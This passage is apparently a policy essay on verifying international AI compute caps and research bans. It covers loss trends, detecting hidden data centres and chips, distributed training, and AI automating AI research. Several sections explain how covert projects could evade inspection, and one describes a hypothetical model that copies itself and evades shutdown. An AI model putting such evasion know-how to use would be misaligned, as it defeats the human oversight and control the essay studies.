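On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives unusually direct evidence about the company's own progress. It reports how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text after pretraining, as measured by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of two is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

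Two days later, the evaluation group METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fitted a trend with one bend to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code that the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

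That 7.1 doesn't belong in the erosion formula. Loss falls both when a company finds better methods and when it uses more compute, and OpenAI's curve doesn't separate the two. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that involves no lasting acceleration. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem, so two years of accumulated research and unused computing power arrived in its models within a few months. If so, the steep part of the curve mostly shows OpenAI catching up.

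The flat part of the curve covers the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The finished models improved greatly in that time, so nearly all of that gain must have come from later stages of training and from reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord, cited in the post, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The blogger doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of test data.

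Two indices of overall capability stayed on trend while perplexity didn't. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR tentatively suggested in a research note of 5 December that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens.

The new data show that OpenAI's base models are improving much faster, but not that the compute needed for a given ability is falling faster. The decline could still speed up soon. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. If the compute needed in the earlier example fell tenfold in the first year and sixtyfold each year after that, the cap would last 2.1 years instead of three.

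Pachocki has also suggested using loss itself as a limit. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike a FLOP cap, this limit wouldn't have to be lowered as training methods improved, because a developer with better methods would reach it after less training. But it ignores reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train. Rival governments would also find it hard to verify compliance, because a foreign inspector can't work out a model's loss by counting chips.

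### Would progress slow down under a cap?

The estimates of algorithmic progress come from years in which training runs were growing quickly. If better methods help mainly in large runs, progress under a cap would be slower than any of these estimates, and the cap would last longer.

The main evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which sought to explain an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers replaced the improved components of a small, modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two each, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

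The team then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at a range of sizes. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, the team could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The move to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data together supplied 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of the apparently steady progress came from two older ideas whose benefits grew as companies used more compute, and a cap on compute would end that growth.

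Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP while the conclusions reach to 10^23, which is a long extrapolation. The team also tested only some of the known improvements. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online reply to an argument that relied on the study, lists many methods from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that the experiments left out. The team did not test better training data either, which may account for the larger share of the progress.

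Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. These runs were a hundred thousand times smaller than MIRI's cap, and Patel and Han warn that careful selection of data may matter less for large models. They also think that much research on model design has served to make larger runs possible, and such research would be worth little under a cap.

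Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how much the usual estimates of algorithmic progress would fall if compute stayed constant. He wants to know whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips, but the same calculation applies to a cap on compute. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP the next. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to produce the better model, so the company reports a gain of about three times. To find the gain at constant compute, it should instead use the new methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP and see how much compute the old methods would need to match it. In the example, they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson thinks the real correction is also small, because companies probably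 compare models only a few months apart.

With the thousandfold gap in the earlier example, the cap would last about seven and a half years at a rate of 2.5 times a year, and about eleven years at Patel and Han's rate of 1.9 times. The counterargument therefore seems partly right. A cap would probably slow algorithmic progress, and this evidence suggests that the slowdown would make the cap last years longer, but a regime meant to last for decades would still need another way to hold research back.

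Researchers can also make discoveries in small runs and use them in large ones. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, entrants try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, half the number that MIRI's draft would leave uninspected. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* describes one early entry, the training method Muon, as a breakthrough. The developers of Kimi K2 later used a version of Muon to train their model on 15.5 trillion tokens. Not every trick works at larger scale, but a cap on large runs would leave companies with many idle chips for small experiments.

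Scale-dependence should handicap a secret project more than the inspected developers. The earlier illustration of Plan A assumed that hidden developers who copied an algorithm got its full benefit. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a project with few chips would often get much less from the same algorithm, and leaks would do less damage than that illustration suggests. Better data would still help such a project a great deal, as Patel and Han's small runs show.

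## How far monitoring must reach as the limit falls

Inspectors can enforce a ban on dangerous training only if they know about every group of chips that could carry it out. As methods improve, the same training needs fewer chips, so monitoring that starts with a few giant data centres has to spread to smaller sites, and perhaps eventually to ordinary computers.

An H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year. If a dangerous system takes 10^27 FLOP, as in the earlier illustration, a cheat who can wait a year needs about 80,000 H100s. If it takes 10^25 FLOP, 800 are enough. The number needed falls tenfold about every two years if methods improve threefold a year, and every year if they improve tenfold.

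*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of chips in monitored data centres, making sure that new chips go to monitored data centres, and finding existing undeclared chips. It examines how feasible each task remains as the size of the facilities that must be monitored falls from 100,000 H100-equivalents (the combined capacity of 100,000 H100 chips) to 100. The search for undeclared chips is the most likely to fail.

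Chips in monitored data centres are easier to control. Inspectors can use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it was what the operator said. If they still have doubts, they can cut the power to the whole building. These measures don't depend on how large a dangerous training run is, although the cost rises as more sites come under inspection. But the study doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or the legal and commercial obstacles.

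### What gives a data centre away

A data centre seen from above differs from other large buildings mainly in its cooling equipment. The table combines the study's findings on cooling and power with the number of operations each facility could perform in a year at 40% of its theoretical speed.

| H100-equivalents | Operations in a year | Power | Cooling visible from outside | How many sites are similar |
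|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | A small part of the group below |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, odd on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 data centres of at least this size worldwide |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus other businesses |
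| 100 | 1.3 × 10^24 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of other businesses |

Satellites work well for detecting data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The main evidence is a test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The detection limit also depends on power, not on the number of chips, so as chips do more work per watt, a site that stays under 10 megawatts will be able to train larger models.

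Electricity records can help if the power company cooperates. But a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, and a load of 0.1 megawatts could come from a supermarket. Inspectors who relied on such signs to find small clusters would have to enter a great many buildings that had nothing to do with AI.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten say that even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more optimistically that governments could find every relevant data centre as long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. A site could generate its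 own electricity to avoid conspicuous power lines, but running 10,000 chips on diesel would take about one tanker truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would take 20. This is reassuring about finding hidden sites of the size in the table's top row, but much less so for the bottom two rows.

Proposed treaties differ in how much they depend on finding small sites. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would ban training runs above a specific amount of compute. The limit is 10^27 FLOP in two of them, 10^25 in another, and 10^24 in MIRI's draft. A year-long run of 10^27 FLOP needs a facility that satellites can probably see, while one of 10^24 needs about 80 H100s. The two proposals with the highest limits would still regulate much smaller facilities, starting at about 100 H100s in one and 1,000 in the other.

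Lowering the limit also changes who has to accept inspectors. With a high limit, it is mostly large cloud companies and AI developers, which already deal with regulators. Armed forces are harder to inspect. Barnett points out that a state may refuse to let rivals into a military data centre even if it has nothing to hide, and the rivals then can't tell whether it does. With a low limit, inspectors also have to visit universities and small firms. MIRI's draft would require those visits from the start, because it covers any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

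### Following the chips instead

A regime can avoid much of this searching by tracking chips from the time they are made. The supply chain depends on few companies besides TSMC and ASML. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore record almost every new chip, and governments could halt production if that failed. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain.

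Controls on chip factories weaken slowly as the limit falls. If older and simpler chips become good enough for dangerous training, a secret factory becomes easier to build. But the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the small data centres that inspectors would by then be looking for.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. According to Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, analysts could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these 3.4 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Analysts may also know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large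 data centres covered only 15% of the chips, though it didn't try to include smaller sites.

If governments controlled all new production, they would need to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. The number of chips they missed would not grow, but those chips would become more dangerous as methods improved. Suppose inspectors miss a cluster of 1,000 H100s because it is far too small to train a system that needs 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, after about four years the cluster could train that system in a one-year run. At the tenfold rate, this would take less than two years.

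### How much compute could stay hidden

*Introducing Plan A* predicts that the two governments will locate 98.5% of existing AI chips from electricity use and sales records. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo gives a similar figure, about 99%, for the share of AI compute in large data centres that countries could declare.

The supplement on covert projects to AI Futures Project's *Plan A* also estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it tried, according to a reader's comment that quotes it and suggests further research. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently, and that China takes only what it can without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence of a violation. The team says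 its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so this range comes to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. Scott Alexander's introduction to the plan uses 1.5%, which is slightly above the top of the range.

Estimates of chip smuggling offer a partial check on these numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. That was roughly 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China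 by the amount each seemed to sell. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected.

Three per cent is twice the share that Plan A expects to stay hidden, but the comparison isn't quite fair. These smugglers had to get past American officials, while selling the chips inside China was legal. Under Plan A, China would have agreed to declare its chips, and many of the smuggled ones may be in ordinary data centres that it would declare. The total stock is also growing so fast that the same 660,000 chips would be only 0.3% of the scenario's chips in 2029. Still, the estimate shows that sales records can fail to reveal where hundreds of thousands of chips are, and a government planning to cheat could leave those chips off its declaration.

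### Why a small share might need a decade

Plan A says it can tolerate some hidden chips because AI research depends heavily on compute. Its best guess is that researchers with a tenth of the compute would take six times as long to get through an intelligence explosion, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. A member of the Plan A team, commenting on *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, says a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

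If each tenfold cut in compute multiplies the time needed by six, a thirtyfold cut multiplies it by 6^1.48, or about 14. The hidden project would then take about 14 years to do work that would have taken a leading laboratory one year. The ends of the team's range give 6 and 22 years. The team's own model is more detailed, but this simple version shows that the result depends heavily on how compute affects the time needed, which nobody has measured well. AI Futures Project lists this among the questions most in need of research.

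A covert project would need less time if it didn't have to do all the research itself. It could copy published algorithms, which is why Plan A favors progress from chips rather than algorithms. It could steal a finished model's weights, though the scenario assumes that governments soon become confident they can prevent this. It might also learn from the outputs of legal models, which is called distillation, or secretly use those models as researchers. Plan A relies on monitoring inference to stop legal models from doing such research, and it calls for better ways to limit what a covert project could gain through distillation. It treats covert projects as a much greater concern if the deal begins after AI has already taken over much of AI research.

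A far more efficient kind of AI would invalidate this calculation. One commenter notes that, by some estimates, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the theoretical speed of one H100. By that measure, a project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would have enough hardware to match more than a million brains, if its developers knew how to use it. The team replied that design breakthroughs that work with far less compute than the leading models use are rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. This argument is reasonable for the next few years, but weaker over a decade in which, under Plan A, vast numbers of very capable AIs would be studying how minds like theirs work.

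The same hidden chips would be a bigger problem for MIRI's agreement than for Plan A. In one branch of Plan A's scenario, the hidden project has 500,000 H100-equivalents. These could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in under an hour and a half, and 10^27 in about two months. Under Plan A, the inspected developers would probably already have something better, but under MIRI's agreement nobody else would. MIRI's team wants to act sooner, when there are fewer chips to hide. One per cent of the world's stock was about 220,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with two million in Plan A's scenario for 2029.

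### Many small clusters working as one

The arithmetic so far is based on a training run in one building. Runs normally take place in one building because the chips have to exchange updates constantly over very fast connections. In low-bandwidth distributed training, chips at each site work mostly on their own and exchange results less often, so slower connections between sites are enough. Several clusters that are each too small to need inspection could then together exceed the limit.

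If splitting up the work lost no efficiency, five clusters of 16 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in a year, and 5,000 clusters could perform 10^27. In practice, it loses a lot. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run, which used specialised AI chips, at about 0.1% of the size of a frontier run.

Barnett describes several ways governments could respond if the technique improves. They could limit the memory of uninspected clusters. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes in total, just enough to hold the weights of the largest open models, which take up around one terabyte. Training a model takes several times more memory than its weights do, so each cluster could train only a smaller model. Governments could also lower the 16-chip limit, which would bring more owners under monitoring, or have intelligence agencies look for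 distributed projects.

Another option is to ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. This would be much more intrusive than inspecting data centres, because it involves watching the traffic of people who may own no AI chips. Barnett also warns that a competent adversary might evade it. MIRI's approach is to restrict research on distributed training before this kind of monitoring becomes necessary.

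### The surveillance objection

Several critics of Plan A said regulating chips would create an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replies that the rules apply to an industry, not to the public. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would also have to publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and prove they were running the code they claimed. Eventually the chips would have software that let either the American or the Chinese government stop them.

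Alexander compares this to the way the United States regulates medicines such as Xanax, where manufacturers and pharmacies also have to register and admit inspectors. He guesses that the rules would move the chip industry from about the middle to about the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying its regulation is. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration imposed some comparable rules on chip sales to China, including checks on buyers and their customers, with little public protest.

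Phones and laptops would be exempt at first. They don't contain AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and they are very inefficient when linked together. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander thinks even the Chinese government couldn't secretly organise that.

This could change if AI made the economy grow so fast that factories produced far more consumer devices. Plan A suggests acting if production seems on course to roughly double from its current level, which at present growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s. Governments could then cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. People would pay more for some devices, but they wouldn't need a licence to own one.

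The reply works well for the regime that Plan A describes, but better algorithms would weaken it just as higher production would. If the compute needed for a given model fell threefold a year, the share of the world's devices needed would fall from 5–10% to about 1% after two years and about 0.1% after four. Even 0.1% is millions of devices, which would be hard to commandeer in secret. Powerful gaming computers are a more serious concern, because far fewer of them would be needed. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis. Redesigning new chips also wouldn't change the ones people already own.

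Alexander's comparison with medicines also depends on AI chips having few owners. He contrasts the rules for Xanax with the ban on cocaine, whose enforcement led to no-knock raids and street searches. AI chips resemble Xanax as long as a few factories make them and most sit in large data centres. If a small cluster in an ordinary building became dangerous, enforcement would look more like the war on drugs. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

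## Limits on research, and models that cannot be taken back

A compute cap meant to last for decades seems to need a limit on research that reduces the compute required to train dangerous models. Barnett thinks governments would need some limit of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. MIRI's draft agreement would ban the research, while Plan A would require it to be published and regulate which discoveries companies may use. Both restrictions become harder to enforce as AI systems take over researchers' work.

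### What MIRI would ban

Scher and colleagues propose restrictions on research, though they call them "normally a bad idea." The compute needed to build a dangerous system is falling steadily, and they worry that it could also drop suddenly. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another drop like that could undermine a treaty with little warning. People learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

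The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training across scattered sites or evading the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chip design is on the list partly because more efficient chips make a data centre easier to hide.

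A division of the treaty's technical body would sort this research into controlled work, which governments must monitor, and prohibited work, which they must stop. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

That boundary would be hard to draw. Safety researchers did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Companies then used the method to turn text predictors into popular chatbots. A regulator who saw the early papers could easily have approved them as safety research. The draft allows the division to revise its categories, but a method may already be public by the time it does.

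American law offers a partial precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Courts have not settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. AI research is a much larger and more commercial field than bomb design, so a ban would probably bring the question back to court.

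### Checking what researchers do

Inspectors would keep track of the people likely to have new research ideas, since they can't count the ideas themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know at least the basics of AI. It looks manageable to track the companies' technical staff, but not everyone who knows the basics.

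Each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers whose work is close to the restricted areas, punishes violations, and gives people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview each other's researchers, monitor where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects resemble banned research. Governments might also offer incentives. For example, the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so they would have less reason to work on nuclear weapons for others.

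The draft also tries to make it safer to report a violation. It would void nondisclosure agreements that cover violations, prohibit retaliation against informants and their families, and offer them asylum. Some people inside a secret project may themselves fear superintelligence, and the risk that one of them will talk could deter a government from starting one. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but warn that states might see this as bribing their citizens to betray them.

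Several of these checks depend on the suspected government's cooperation. A researcher's home state may oversee the interviews, and few people would reveal a state programme in front of an official from that state. After a credible tip, inspectors could demand access to a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself, which would look suspicious but wouldn't prove anything.

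Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that states may be no more willing to open classified research programmes than to open military data centres. He is somewhat reassured that there are few leading researchers, since a rival might notice if many of them went to work on something secret.

Limits on research would be hardest to enforce against small teams. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to AI, and Muon, the training method from the NanoGPT speedrun, shows how little hardware a useful discovery can take. The checks would therefore work better against large programmes than against these small-scale discoveries, which could most easily make chip controls useless. A ban should still slow such discoveries, because most researchers want legal jobs, funding and colleagues to talk to,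 but it is unlikely to stop them all.

AI Futures Project wants to speed up work on two technologies that might help: lie detectors, and AI auditors that could examine private information without revealing it to the other side. A reliable lie detector would make interviews far more useful, but a government could also use it to test its citizens' loyalty.

### Publishing research instead

Plan A would let outsiders read about AI research and run the same experiments as company researchers. A METR employee argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this would make rules much easier to write and enforce.

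The argument draws on METR's experience assessing risks at AI companies. METR had to send its questions in advance, and each had to be obviously connected to the risk that AI systems would pursue the wrong goals. This ruled out basic requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence. A friend of the blogger compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

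With open research, outsiders wouldn't need to guess in advance which facts mattered. Researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and a motive to complain, could point out a dangerous practice as it happened. But companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The blogger expects governments will probably have to settle for outside auditing, which is METR's own work, and thinks it could achieve a lot.

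Openness also lets a secret project use others' discoveries, a risk that Plan A acknowledges and accepts. Keeping discoveries inside monitored laboratories would reduce this risk, but if American and Chinese inspectors were both present, the two governments best able to run a secret project would both learn the most efficient methods. Each would then have to trust the other not to use them.

Whether publishing research does more good than harm depends on what researchers discover. Publishing a method that works only with huge numbers of chips helps regulators and does little for a hidden project, but publishing one that works on modest hardware could be disastrous. Regulators often won't know which kind a method is until someone has tested it, and under Plan A the results of that test would be public too.

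### When AI does the research

A ban aimed at a few thousand people is no longer enough once AI systems can do their work. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave detailed evidence of how much of this work AI was doing at the company. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by about four, but Anthropic expects the true effect to be somewhat smaller.

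Experiments with a fixed goal show a larger change. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original program is, so these results don't mean Claude could make frontier training 52 times cheaper.

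Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of how to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best result the strong model could reach. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring system, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

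In June, people were still mostly better than AI at choosing what to work on. Anthropic looked at 129 research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what it would have done at that point. A separate Claude judged the suggestion better than the person's choice in 64% of them. In 127 other cases, where the person had chosen well, Claude did better only about 20% of the time.

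METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that combines many tests. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

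The 80% is only a guess, and the public version of METR's report omits the evidence for its view that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. The jump in OpenAI's pretraining results doesn't settle the question either, since gw can explain it by human research and delayed scaling. But the trend impressed forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that without a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers.

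A METR staff member quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. A cap on the size of training runs wouldn't stop those efficiency gains. MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't clearly seem able to advance AI research much. It is difficult to say the same of the models in use in December 2026. Governments that signed the treaty now would have to withdraw the best of them or monitor what they do.

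Suppose a government has hidden 1,000 H100s. At 40% of their theoretical speed, which is generous for inference, they could run about 4,000 copies of a model with a trillion weights, each writing 50 tokens a second. That is close to the technical staff of all the leading companies combined. Running the copies would leave no chips for experiments, which would hold back their research a great deal. But no researcher would have to disappear from a university or company, and far fewer people would know enough to become whistleblowers.

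Barnett describes two ways to monitor inference. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research, or make sure chips run only approved models. The first is difficult because improving a training program looks much like other programming. The second avoids that problem only if the approved models are too weak to do dangerous research and the inspectors have found the chips.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

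*The Closing Window*, Barnett's August 2026 paper, describes 15 ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI. It sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | | Existing chips that nobody can track; new chip production that nobody can track | Ways to defeat monitoring in data centres |
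| Weaker training limits | Continued algorithmic progress; new approaches and longer inference | Training across scattered sites; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Development of such a model; its release; release of a model that can operate autonomously | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

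These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and some are debatable. For example, a company that had become essential to the economy and the armed forces might not lose its influence easily. The general pattern is still plausible. Governments can find chips and change their policies, but they can't erase knowledge of a method or be sure of recovering every copy of a model.

Developing a dangerous model is central to the analysis, because eight of the other pathways can lead directly to it. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes models that could do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor, even if they could do little harm themselves. Companies have strong reasons to build such a model, and its danger may be less obvious than that of a model that can design a weapon.

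Once a model exists, controlling it is much harder than preventing its training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. To prevent its use, inspectors would have to control every small cluster that could run it, including those that MIRI's draft does not cover.

Deleting the model wouldn't solve this, because a government couldn't prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors can watch a crew cut up a missile, but they can't tell from a file whether someone has copied it. Normal training also spreads copies over many chips and saves intermediate versions. Tamper-proof records would help, but someone with access to the hardware, most easily the developer, might still extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips. A government could therefore delete every copy of its model and still face a rival that kept its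 own as insurance.

If someone publishes or steals a model's weights, even an agreement between all the major governments may not be enough. The worst case is a dangerous model that can obtain computing power, copy itself and evade attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a study by RAND, an American research institute, of extreme responses such as shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Even those might fail, since some data centres have shielding against such pulses.

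### Whether to act before the danger is clear

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before a company trains it. Governments might recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Barnett therefore advises them to act early with measures that cost relatively little and would not stop development. They could track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor data centres, and require companies to report what their models can do.

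Suppose waiting a year to act saves a cost c but brings a probability q of losing an option worth V. Waiting makes sense only if c is greater than qV. If the option is worth a thousand times the annual cost of a chip register but only twenty times that of a research ban, a 0.1% chance of losing it justifies the register, while the ban requires at least a 5% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same uncertainty can justify a register long before it justifies a ban. Ignorance about the danger level isn't enough to determine when a ban should start, because it would also have supported one in 2019.

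Barnett's measures also have non-financial drawbacks. He suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and having them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would make chips easier to track, but it could add to the influence of the technology companies that he expects to lobby against restraint. Restricting exports of chip-making equipment would keep production concentrated, but it would deepen Chinese suspicion of arms control. States that expect a ban may stockpile chips before it takes effect.

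A reader of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten asked what would happen if governments prepared for superintelligence and progress turned out to be slow. With a chip register, some companies would probably have done unnecessary paperwork. A research ban would do much more harm. Governments could lift it, but that wouldn't help patients who had died waiting for a treatment that better AI might have found. Officials might also be reluctant to give up their powers over researchers. Barnett rates how hard it would be to recover from too little restraint, but not from too much.

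The time needed to build a verification system is a better reason to start early. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that chip security that a determined government couldn't defeat would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might take only months. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the best tools may arrive after AI has taken over AI research. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warns that verification systems for earlier arms control agreements took decades to build. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) complains that the company's analysis never mentions China, which would have to take part in any global pause. If the US and Chinese governments agreed on a limit before better tools were ready, they would have to keep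 inspectors in each other's data centres or switch the chips off.

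## The time to answer a violation and the incentive to cheat

Inspectors in a rival's data centres can deter a breakout only if they find it early enough for their own government to respond. An inspection system that usually needs a year to notice cheating may be good enough if cheating takes two years to give the cheater an advantage, but it is nearly useless if that takes two months. The response window, which is the time a state has to detect and answer a breakout before it loses its position, can get shorter during a pause even if nobody cheats.

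### Two states and four outcomes

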